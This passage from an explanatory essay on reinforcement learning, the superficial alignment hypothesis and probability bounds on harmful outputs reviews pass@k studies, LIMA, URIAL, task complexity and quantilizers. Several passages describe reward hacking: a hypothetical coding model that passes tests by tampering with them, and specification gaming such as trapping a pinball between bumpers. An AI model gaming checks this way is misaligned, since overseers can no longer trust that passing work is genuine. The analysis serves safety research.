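GRPO's formula helps to explain the difference. Suppose that n attempts in a group of G succeed, and that a certain shortcut appears in k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of the attempts that contain the shortcut shows that training favors it when

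k₊/n > k₋/(G − n)

The shortcut must therefore be more common among successes than among failures. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate everything in a successful attempt, including illegal steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO tends to suppress such steps if they appear more often in failures.

The zeros at levels 4 and 5 are strong evidence but not proof of impossibility. If all 16,384 attempts at one level fail, the average success rate across its 16 problems is below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. The difficulty also comes partly from the token limit. With more tokens, the pretrained model might solve the same strings one rule at a time. So the trained model gained the ability to compress a procedure, which counts as new only under that limit.

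Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B on a task about simplifying logic circuits. They first used demonstrations to teach it to remove one gate at a time, then applied GRPO. At four levels of difficulty where single-gate solutions were too long, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems within 16 attempts, while the starting checkpoint rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. On 7 of 9 circuits, the trained model also correctly replaced "X or (Y xor Y)" with X ("Y xor Y" is always false). Neither training stage had demonstrated or required this simplification, so memorized solutions can't explain it.

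Evidence from agents that use tools is weaker. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested questions that need two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt, the base agent solved 77 of 100 questions and the trained agent solved 81. Five questions were solved only by the trained agent and one only by the base agent. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so the difference could easily be luck.

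Zhai and colleagues call the result a real expansion because the trained agent's lead grew with more attempts. Their definition of expansion requires a problem that the base agent can't solve in any number of attempts, but an agent that fails 64 times could still have a success rate as high as 4.6%. The cause they identify also resembles reweighting. Training shifted the agent toward strategies it already used, and most of the improvement came from how it combined search results. The search tool itself raised the ceiling for both agents by letting them look up facts they didn't know.

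### Factual recall

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's recall of facts without teaching it new ones. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without written reasoning, and rewarded only correct answers. They removed test questions about facts that also appeared in the training questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 30% to 46%.

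With one or two attempts, the trained model often did as well as the original model did with 16 or 32, and the gap between them narrowed substantially by 256 attempts. The original model could therefore already produce most of the correct answers. Training also helped most with questions the original model sometimes answered correctly. Among test questions whose most likely answer was originally wrong, training corrected about 52% of those where the right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times in 128 samples, and between 6% and 13% of those where it had never appeared. The model never received a reward for any of these facts, so the improvement must have carried over from other questions.

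Questions that the model never answered correctly in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full improvement. They were useful because the model could answer many of them correctly, but only rarely. A fact that the model recalls 0.5% of the time is absent from 128 samples about 53% of the time. Training returns to the same question repeatedly, and once a correct answer appeared, GRPO made it more common.

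This worked only when rewards weren't too rare overall. On SimpleQA, a harder benchmark, the models answered about 4% to 5% of questions correctly, and training barely changed that. On Natural Questions, a stricter checker that required the exact wording of the reference answer also removed most of the benefit, and Llama rose only to 32%. The model had the same knowledge with either checker, but it had fewer successes to learn from with the stricter one.

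### What demonstrations add

Training on demonstrations can increase the number of problems a model solves, even on benchmarks where reinforcement learning reduces it. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one set of mathematics problems, once with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions and once with reinforcement learning using DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They gave each model 256 attempts per question on six benchmarks. Fine-tuning increased the number of questions solved on four benchmarks and left it unchanged on two, with 101 questions gained and 50 lost in total. DAPO increased the number on two benchmarks and reduced it on four.

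On Minerva, DAPO was still better for users who make only one attempt per question. It solved 40.8% of the questions that way, compared with 36.0% for fine-tuning. With 256 attempts, fine-tuning solved 66.9% and DAPO solved 55.2%. Yue and colleagues also report that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, can add reasoning patterns that the base model lacks.

How much fine-tuning helps depends on the number and variety of demonstrations. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and tried different methods on checkpoints saved during that training. On grade-school mathematics, fine-tuning on one solution per problem did worse than reinforcement learning when the model had one attempt at each problem, and about as well when it had 8 or 32. Fine-tuning on an average of 23 solutions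 per problem beat reinforcement learning at both 8 and 32 attempts. Varied solutions presumably show the model several routes to an answer, any of which may work on a new problem. Few developers can afford that many good solutions to every problem.

Poor demonstrations can lower the ceiling. In Zhai and colleagues' study, the agent solved 73 two-search questions after fine-tuning on 200 search examples, down from 77 before. It solved three new questions and failed seven it had previously solved, which is again a small enough difference to be luck. The researchers built the examples from annotations that marked the relevant facts, so the examples may have taught the agent a narrow way of searching. Wu and colleagues used many more worked solutions, which may explain why they found the opposite.

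Fine-tuning may also change what later reinforcement learning does. When Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to their checkpoints, it raised accuracy both with one attempt and with 32. On a checkpoint pretrained on only 4 billion tokens, it raised accuracy with one attempt from about 2% to about 18%, though some runs on such early checkpoints failed to improve. When they fine-tuned the checkpoints first, reinforcement learning raised accuracy with one attempt but lowered it with 32. Bansal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning, rather than reinforcement learning itself, restricts exploration.

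That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to pretrained models in mathematics, and the base models still overtook the trained ones. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, but many of the crossings in the earlier study took more attempts than that. Their base models might also have overtaken the trained ones if they had allowed more attempts.

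Combining imitation and reinforcement learning at each step may work better than applying them one after the other. When Bansal and colleagues averaged the two updates at each step, the model did better with 32 attempts than under any other method that used one solution per problem. The rewards reinforce successes that the model samples, and the demonstrations supply others that it misses.

### Predicting what training will do

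Measurements of a model before training can help predict what reinforcement learning will add. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested two possible predictors: whether the model can already produce complete solutions, and whether it has mastered the separate skills a solution requires.

The tasks combined two simple operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. Operation G adds 3 to the first digit, so 12345 becomes 42345. Each test problem required two to four operations in a row, including at least one of each kind. Qu prepared several versions of three small models and then gave every version the same GRPO training. The results for Qwen3-1.7B were:

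| Practice before reinforcement learning | Problems solved within 64 attempts, before | One-attempt accuracy, before | One-attempt accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F only, then 100 combined problems | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F only, then 300 combined problems | 3.3% | 0.3% | 17.2% |
| F and G separately | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G separately, then 100 combined problems | 18.0% | 6.4% | 45.2% |
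| F and G separately, then 300 combined problems | 89.3% | 75.1% | 98.8% |

After practicing F and G separately, this model could perform each operation almost perfectly but never combined them correctly, so it earned no rewards and learned nothing. After a hundred demonstrations of combined problems, it sometimes succeeded, and reinforcement learning then made those successes much more common. In Li and Liu's terms, the demonstrations moved the task from behind a barrier into the tail.

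Gemma-3-1B seemed to be an exception. After separate practice on F and G, it also solved none of the test problems in 64 attempts each, yet reinforcement learning raised its single-attempt accuracy to 47.6%. Qu then examined the training problems and found that the model had solved 6 out of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough to start learning. A test on held-out problems can therefore miss the rare successes that get rewarded in training, just as 128 samples missed many facts in Yang and colleagues' study.

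Across all three models, only versions that could reach some complete solutions improved. Qu hasn't shown that knowing whether a model has mastered the separate skills helps predict improvement once one knows how often complete solutions appear. The version of Qwen3-1.7B that was trained on F and then on 300 combined problems still failed every separate test of G, yet it improved because it sometimes used G correctly within a full solution. So a test of separate skills can miss an ability that the model has when solving a full problem.

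Bansal and colleagues saw a similar pattern in ordinary mathematics, where checkpoints with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k afterward. On hard problems, adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to pretraining increased the gain from reinforcement learning much more than making the model four times larger did. When successes are too rare to reinforce, adding relevant pretraining data may therefore help more than using a larger model or running reinforcement learning for longer.

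Most of the pass@k comparisons use open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and some of the clearest results come from artificial tasks. Yue and colleagues also compared Magistral-Medium, a proprietary model of undisclosed size, with its starting point, Mistral-Medium-3. Outside researchers can't make this kind of comparison for many frontier systems because the developers haven't released the base models. Those developers may also combine reinforcement learning with demonstrations, tools and partial rewards on a much larger scale, so the losses measured in small open models may not occur in their systems.

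## If alignment is superficial, does the ceiling matter?

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a language model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it a style of answering. If so, the base model may already produce good answers fairly often, in which case selecting among its outputs would be enough and the ceiling would rarely matter. The evidence for the hypothesis is good for style and format, mixed for knowledge and reasoning, and thin for reliable behavior. Even when a very small change can adapt a model, getting the same results by selecting among the unmodified model's outputs can take an impractical number of samples.

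### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) hypothesized in *LIMA* that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with ...". A subdistribution is part of what the base model already produces, so this describes something close to conditioning. They also drew a testable corollary that a small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model if alignment is mostly about style.

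Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model, on 1,000 prompts with answers, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves in the uniform tone of a helpful assistant, and drew the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts and judged its answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, in 65%. Zhou and colleagues also read 50 of LIMA's answers and found that 88% did what the prompt asked.

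This was a striking result in 2023, when developers were using up to millions of examples. But the 43% includes ties, so the crowd workers still preferred GPT-4 on most prompts, and the test mainly covered open-ended requests, where a well-organized answer makes a good impression. The experiment also changed the model's weights, so it showed that a short training run could turn the base model into a good assistant, but not how often the base model would have given such answers without that training.

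### Comparing a base model with its tuned version

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked at what tuning changes token by token. They had Llama-2-7b-chat, a tuned model, answer 1,000 prompts by always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave its base model, Llama-2-7b, the same prompt and answer so far, and checked how it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time.

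The tokens that ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or the beginnings of refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". In an answer about Chihuahuas, the base model would also have chosen most of the tokens that gave the breed's name, length and weight. The two models also differed less as an answer went on. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in two other pairs of models and took it as direct support for the hypothesis.

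The comparison makes the base model look closer to the tuned one than it is. At every position, the base model continues text that the tuned model has written. The test therefore measures how the base model would continue an assistant's opening, but gives little evidence of how often it would write that opening itself.

High ranks can also hide low probabilities. A token outside the top three has a probability of at most 1/4, because at least three others are more likely, and a token in second or third place has at most 1/2. With the average shares above, a 200-token answer contains about 16 of the first kind and 29 of the second. The base model's probability for that answer is then at most

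4⁻¹⁶ × 2⁻²⁹ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁹

Selection would practically never find that particular answer, but the comparison doesn't measure the total probability of all equally good ones.

### Prompting in place of tuning

Lin and colleagues then tried to turn base models into assistants with URIAL, a 1,011-token prompt. It contains general instructions and three example answers, which open in a friendly way, go through the subject point by point and end with a short summary. Like any new prompt, URIAL changes the starting distribution, so its success doesn't show what selection could do from the original distribution.

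Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on Just-Eval, a set of 1,000 requests. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. For two of the three base models, the base model with URIAL scored higher than the developer's tuned version. Lin and colleagues thought that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still need tuning.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more base models and compared them with their official tuned versions. They used MT-Bench, in which a language model grades the answers to a question and a follow-up, each from 1 to 10. Each pair in the table gives the score for the base model with URIAL, then the score for the tuned model.

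| Model | Just-Eval average | MT-Bench, first question | MT-Bench, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 / 4.47 | 5.75 / 7.14 | 3.91 / 5.91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 / 4.67 | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 4.63 / 4.44 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | not tested | 6.99 / 8.06 | 5.55 / 7.21 |
| Llama-3-70B | not tested | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | not tested | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 |

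URIAL's two wins on Just-Eval hold up on the first question of each MT-Bench conversation, but they look like exceptions. Tuning did better on first questions with every other model Zhao and colleagues tested, and better on follow-up questions with all the models. URIAL's follow-up scores are low partly because each example in its prompt contains only one question. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two questions, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73. Adding more high-quality examples also helped a little, but the gains leveled off after 10 to 30 examples.

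They also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same examples, using as few as 3 and as many as 4,000. With high-quality data, the two methods scored almost the same on first questions, but fine-tuning was clearly better on follow-ups. So the developers' lead on first questions seems to come from having more or better training data, while their lead on follow-ups comes at least partly from training itself.

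The result most relevant to selection concerns the decoder settings. Lin and colleagues always chose the most probable token and penalized repetition. With those settings and no examples in the prompt, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first questions, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. The weights were the same, so the choice of tokens alone was enough to get most of the URIAL score from the base model. Sampling at higher temperatures made the base model much worse, whereas the tuned model did about equally well with all the settings. Tuning had apparently moved probability away from the poor continuations that those decoder settings avoid.

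### What larger training sets add

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that the early evidence relied on chat and on judges' preferences. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and separately on 1,000 examples of a single task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 14.7% after training on LIMA and 46.5% after training on mathematics examples. On questions that require combining two facts, the corresponding figures were 21% and 36%.

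In mathematics, a judge's preferences would have given the opposite impression. GPT-4o compared both models' answers to the GSM8K problems using the grading instructions from *LIMA*. It preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained one 0.24% of the time, evidently because it rewarded the conversational style and overlooked the wrong answers.

Raghavendra and colleagues then sorted the models' mistakes into format errors and reasoning errors. Format errors leveled off after about 100 training examples, as the hypothesis would predict. Reasoning errors kept falling with thousands more, and accuracy rose roughly as a power of the number of examples. They concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

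These results count heavily against the corollary that a few examples are enough, but less so against the claim that abilities come from pretraining. We can't tell from the training curves whether the models learned to reason or only began to make more frequent use of reasoning they could already produce. The second is plausible on GSM8K, where Yue and colleagues found valid reasoning in a base model's answers to nearly all of the hardest problems it solved.

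Lambert goes further and calls the hypothesis wrong. He agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat benchmarks, but says these gains often don't carry over to harder tasks. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, by contrast, can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and improve its scores on a range of reasoning tests. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) similarly says that although much of the difference between base and tuned models lies in stylistic tokens, reasoning may be less superficial than earlier work suggested.

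Lambert has also become more doubtful about a weaker version of the idea, the elicitation theory, which holds that post-training brings out valuable behavior latent in the base model. In an earlier Interconnects blog post, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he called the success of reinforcement learning the "ultimate endorsement" of this theory, because a few thousand problems improved a model's mathematics more than millions of worked examples did. In the 2026 edition of his book, he expects the theory to hold only for lighter training recipes. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, and he notes that developers have since scaled up this stage dramatically.

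"Superficial" becomes an odd word for post-training as the compute budget grows, but the amount of compute doesn't show where an ability came from. A developer could use a great deal of compute to find and reinforce successes that the base model already produces once in ten thousand attempts.

### Task complexity

Much of this disagreement comes from the wording, because the hypothesis doesn't define "capabilities" or specify how small a change has to be to count as superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace both terms with a length in bits. A task T consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring answers. Its complexity at a target score δ, given a model with weights θ, is

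C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that can use θ and scores at least δ on T

Suppose the task is school mathematics and the target score is 90%. One input might be "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", with a score of 1 for "five" and 0 for a wrong answer. Without a language model, a program that reaches 90% would presumably be very long, since it would need to understand English and plan a calculation. A program that can call a language model might need only a short prompt. On this definition, the hypothesis is that for many tasks of practical interest, every program that reaches the target without the pretrained model is long, but at least one that uses the model is short.

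No algorithm can compute the shortest length for every task, but any program that works gives an upper bound. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds:

- programs that add a prompt to each question
- programs that contain some training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering
- programs that contain a set of extra weights and add them to the model

They counted the code, the examples and the extra weights, but not standard software libraries or the model itself. They also compressed the text using the model's own predictions, so a passage that the model gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits.

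Some very short programs worked well. On GSM8K, the unmodified models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 22.6 to 34.4.

Getting the best score out of a model that had only been pretrained could take a much larger program. Olmo 3 7B needed about 0.6 megabytes on GSM8K and about 3 megabytes on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys rules such as "do not use commas". SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached 6.2 gigabytes. At 16 bits per weight, that is about the size of a whole new set of weights, so the program was in effect replacing the model.

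The versions of these models that their developers had post-trained needed far less. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, hardly improved their scores, and their best scores were higher. On GSM8K, SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% before post-training to 82.8% after. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret post-training as sharply reducing the complexity of reaching a strong score that pretraining had already made possible.

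That collapse may be smaller than it looks, both because the two models' post-training data included material based on GSM8K and IFEval, the tests used in the experiment, and because the lengths for the pretrained models are only upper bounds, so shorter programs may exist. The short programs for post-trained models also don't mean that post-training added little. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion tokens, and any information they added to the weights doesn't count toward the program's length.

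The definition shows how both sides of the earlier dispute could be right. A program of a few hundred bytes can take a model most of the way to a good score, but the last few points can require a program thousands of times longer. For Olmo 3 32B on GSM8K, even the largest programs scored barely higher than one of 151 kilobytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to set a length or score that would make an adaptation superficial, so their version of the hypothesis gives a curve of score against program length for each task but doesn't settle whether alignment is superficial overall.

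### Bits of selection and bits of adaptation

Selection also supplies information. Picking one of N samples supplies at most log₂ N bits, which is about 10 bits for a thousand samples, 20 for a million, and 30 for a billion. This is equivalent to the limit on the density ratio of best-of-n, because a factor of at most N is at most log₂ N doublings.

Comparing these 20 bits directly with the 4,358 bits of the short program for Olmo 3 32B would be misleading, because the program works on every question, whereas choosing among samples improves one answer. At a million draws per answer, selection would supply as many bits in total after 219 answers, but that would take 219 million draws, and the next answer would require another million.

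The larger difference is in how far each method can shift the probabilities for a single answer, because the limit on selection doesn't apply to a prompt or a change to the weights, however short. Meeting the earlier requirement, which keeps 90% of the probability at each token, takes a shift of about 30 bits for a 200-token output and 152 bits for a 1,000-token output. Selecting among finished 1,000-token outputs would take about 6 × 10⁴⁵ draws for one success. If the model follows instructions well enough, one sentence stating the requirement produces the necessary shift at either length.

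A small adaptation therefore doesn't imply a small number of draws, or vice versa. Suppose a pretrained model solves a typical school mathematics problem 10% of the time. With a perfect checker, 29 draws give a 95% chance of a correct answer, even if the shortest known program for making the model reliable is gigabytes long. So few draws are enough because selection only has to supply about 3.3 bits per problem. Those bits have to come from the checker, though, and a user who doesn't know the answer may not have a checker.

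Program length also leaves out running time. A few lines of code can make a model produce a billion drafts and return the best. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count Karan and Du's power sampling among the methods that support the hypothesis because it doesn't change the weights, although it generates many times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Determining whether selection would be enough for some purpose requires measuring how often the base model shows the behavior under the original prompt and how reliably a checker recognizes it. Neither the number of examples in *LIMA* (1,000) nor a program length in kilobytes measures either of these.

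### Style, knowledge and conduct

For style and format, selection would probably often be practical. Lin and colleagues also tested base models with only a template marking where the question ended and the answer began. Llama-2-70b scored 3.70 out of 5 for helpfulness and 4.31 for clarity, compared with 4.50 and 4.92 for its tuned version. These averages don't give the probability of a good answer, but a model with such scores must give some decent answers, and a judge who can recognize them may not need many drafts. The weak follow-up scores on MT-Bench suggest that good style in the first answer may not last through a conversation.

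Whether a model knows a fact depends on whether the fact was in the pretraining data. If it was, the base model may have an advantage over the tuned one. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name. Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly gave the new name, Meta, while the tuned version denied the change. They suspect that tuning made the model forget the new name, though a single question is weak evidence.

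The ceiling can matter a lot when a fact was not in the data. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the knowledge cutoff of Llama-3 8B. One was that Miley Cyrus had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The harder question about each event required a second step, such as naming the father of the artist with the most-streamed song. The researchers tested the base model and a version they had first trained to reason in steps about older facts.

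| Information about the events | Base model, two-step questions | Reasoning-trained model, two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 27% |
| Fine-tuning on the events | 37% | 55% |
| The relevant event in the prompt | 34% | 71% |

Both models could take in facts after pretraining, and the one trained to reason made better use of them. A hundred facts are too few to contradict the claim that models learn "almost" everything in pretraining. But a developer who only selects among the base model's outputs can't add even those. The base model may name the right singer by luck, but the selector must already know the fact to pick out that answer.

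The evidence is weakest on dependable conduct. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7b scored 1.57 out of 5 for safety with the bare template, 4.29 with URIAL's three examples, and 4.97 with eight. One of the three examples is a request for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, with a reply that explains the ethical problem and offers constructive suggestions. A few hundred words can change a model's usual response to a harmful request. Zhou and colleagues included 13 partial or full refusals in LIMA's training data. LIMA then responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit.

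Such tests measure typical behavior on a small number of prompts, but a model is dependable only if it rarely fails across all the requests it will receive. LIMA was tested on only 10 malicious prompts, so the 95% confidence interval for its rate of safe answers to such prompts runs from about 26% to 88%. Even a perfect record on the 200 safety prompts in Just-Eval would rule out only failure rates above about 1.5% on requests of that kind.

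More samples wouldn't necessarily help either, because a model can be unreliable even when most of its answers are safe. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are unsafe, and a filter catches 95% of those while passing every safe answer. About 0.55% of the answers that get through are still unsafe, however many the developer samples. The filter's accuracy limits selection in this case, since the base model already produces plenty of safe answers.

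## How far does the ceiling limit harmful outputs?

Reweighting can raise the probability of harmful outputs only by a limited factor, so they stay rare if they are very rare under the base model and the factor is small. The base model's exact support doesn't rule out any harmful text, because a softmax gives every text a positive probability.

### The factor-M guarantee

Let H be the set of all harmful outputs, and let ε = p(H) be the base model's probability of producing one. Suppose that reweighting makes no output more than M times as likely, so q(y) ≤ M·p(y) for every y. Adding up both sides over H gives

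q(H) ≤ M·ε

Nobody has to define or detect the harm for this to hold. It applies to every H, including harms the developer never thought of, even if the reward model gives harmful outputs higher scores.

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, proved this inequality for copying. In their setting, p is a model trained without access to a given copyrighted work. If a deployed model gives no output more than 2ᵏ times the probability that p gives it, the deployed model is at most 2ᵏ times as likely as p to produce something substantially similar to that work. They also point out that the guarantee allows copying when a user pastes the work into the prompt and asks for it to be printed, because p will print it too. A harm can be very rare for one prompt and almost certain for another, so ε always refers to a particular prompt or mix of prompts.

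The table gives M for three methods and the resulting limit on a harm with a base probability of one in a million.

| Method | M | Example | Highest possible q(H) when ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n | n = 100 | 0.0001 |
| Reward tilt, rewards from 0 to 1 | at most exp(1/β) | β = 0.2 | 0.00015 |
| Reward tilt, rewards from 0 to 1 | at most exp(1/β) | β = 0.1 | 0.022 |
| Reward tilt, rewards from 0 to 1 | at most exp(1/β) | β = 0.05 | no useful limit |
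| Conditioning on S | 1/p(S) | p(S) = 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Conditioning on S | 1/p(S) | p(S) = 10⁻⁶ | no useful limit |

The value for best-of-n is the limit on its density ratio given earlier. For a tilt, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the weight exp(r/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β). Z is therefore at least 1, and dividing by it can't raise the ratio above exp(1/β). If rewards ran from 0 to 10 instead, the limit would be exp(10/β), so the limit depends on the range of the rewards as well as on β.

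A bad scorer can come very close to these limits. If a reward model ranks every harmful output above every harmless one, best-of-100 returns a harmful output whenever it draws one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00009999. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses the same factor of n to show that a reward model's errors in comparing pairs of answers matter at most n times as much under best-of-n as under the base model.

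The factors multiply when a developer combines methods. Best-of-16 sampling from a model already tilted at β = 0.2 can raise an output's probability by a factor of up to 16 × 148, or about 2,400.

No such factor limits the effect of a new prompt. In Xun and colleagues' experiment, one sentence in the prompt made mentions of ChatGPT nearly 14,000 times as common. Wahi notes that limiting a prompt's length doesn't by itself usefully limit how much the model's behavior can change.

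### Rare behaviors weaken the protection

Conditioning on S can make a harm at most 1/p(S) times as common, and 1/p(S) is also the average number of draws that rejection sampling needs to get one output showing S. For a behavior that appears once in a thousand outputs, a developer therefore needs a thousand draws per answer on average, and some harms may become up to a thousand times as common. If the behavior is as rare as the harm, this limit does not rule out every returned output being harmful.

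How much a harm's probability grows depends on its overlap with S. A harm that is equally common inside and outside S stays at ε, and one that never occurs together with S disappears. The worst case is a harm that helps an output fall in S. Suppose a coding model honestly passes a difficult set of tests in 1 of every 10,000 drafts, and passes by tampering with the tests equally often. Each draft has a 0.0002 chance of passing, so conditioning on passing makes both kinds of program 5,000 times as common, and half of the returned programs tamper with the tests.

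Better samplers reduce the computation needed but not M, so an efficient sampler isn't evidence that M is small. In the earlier ten-step example, sequential Monte Carlo needed about 100 step-draws per success to produce a behavior with probability 10⁻¹⁰. It still targeted the posterior, so a harm that accompanies the behavior could become up to 10¹⁰ times as common.

### Quantilizers

In 2016, Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a paper proposing the quantilizer, a method built around this guarantee. A quantilizer ranks outputs by score, keeps the top fraction f of a trusted base distribution, and draws at random from it. Taylor calls this fraction q, but q already stands for the reweighted distribution here.

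A quantilizer conditions the base distribution on scoring in the top fraction f, so M is 1/f. Suppose B ranks just above A in the toy case. With f = 0.1, the quantilizer returns B 90% of the time, C 10% of the time, and never D. With f = 0.01, it always returns C.

The same proof bounds average cost if costs are never negative. Multiplying both sides of q(y) ≤ p(y)/f by the cost of y and summing over all outputs shows that the quantilizer's average cost is at most 1/f times the base distribution's. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) states that drawing from the top 10% costs at most 10 times as much on average as relying on the base distribution, and drawing from the top 1% at most 100 times as much.

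A quantilizer with f = 1/M also gets the highest average score possible without making any output more than M times as likely as it is under the base model. It gives the best output as much probability as that limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the total reaches 1. Best-of-10 has a limit of 10 but reaches it only at the very top of the ranking. Its average output is at about the 91st percentile of the base distribution, compared with the 95th for a quantilizer with f = 0.1, which has the same limit.

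Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the guarantee more generally. An output's true value is its score plus a hidden part that the score leaves out. Suppose the hidden part averages at least −k under the base distribution and never exceeds c for any output. The quantilizer's average true value is then at least its average score minus

k/f + c(1 − f)/f

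With k = 1 and f = 0.1, the possible loss is 10 if c = 0 and 19 if c = 1. A positive c weakens the guarantee because hidden benefits in some outputs can offset serious hidden harms in others, so the base distribution's average can still look acceptable. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee, and Carey shows that only copying the base distribution does. If they have a limit, no method with the same largest density ratio can give a stronger guarantee than the quantilizer. A method that ever produces an output the base distribution never produces has no guarantee.

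Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and games in which the score differed from the real goal. In Video Pinball, for example, a player can pile up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Reinforcement learning earned high scores on all three tasks but did poorly on the real goals, and the quantilizers did better on those goals. Compared with plain imitation of human play, a quantilizer with f = 0.01 did much better at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in Video Pinball and in a driving task. Video Pinball was the only task that met the theorem's condition on hidden benefits. These quantilizers were networks trained on the best-scoring demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

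### Choosing the distribution and the fraction

Taylor's theorem assumes a trusted distribution but doesn't supply one. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* says that nobody knows how to write one down explicitly. It suggests instead using a model trained on human text, with a prompt that describes a good person carrying out the task. The model might still continue the text as someone who mistakenly believes they are good.

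The theorem doesn't determine which fraction f to use either. Suppose ε is 10⁻⁶ and a developer will accept a harm rate of 10⁻⁵. Then f can't go below 0.1. If the answer the developer wants appears once in 10,000 outputs, a quantilizer with f = 0.1 returns it at most once in 1,000. Choosing f = 0.0001 could make that answer the usual output, but it would also raise the limit on harm to 1 in 100.

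The forum post concludes that quantilizing has little advantage over using the underlying model, because a quantilizer becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. One reader replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than non-generative models, provided that the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't need much filtering. That comparison seems fairer to Taylor, who proposed quantilizers as an alternative to agents that maximize expected utility, but it doesn't remove the trade-off between power and safety. The post also objects to the amount of computation required, since drawing from the top fraction f takes about 1/f samples per output.

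Another reader wrote that the guarantee disappears if a single action can do unlimited hidden harm. The theorem as Carey states it doesn't limit how bad a single output can be, only how bad outputs are on average. But in practice it is hard to establish from samples that the average is acceptable when one unseen output could outweigh all the rest.

MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One likely reason is that the increases in probability multiply over a series of decisions. If a quantilizer with f = 0.1 makes ten decisions in a row, a harmful plan that requires all ten can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely. The probability of a harm that needs only one bad decision grows much less, because it is at most the sum of the limits on that probability at each step.

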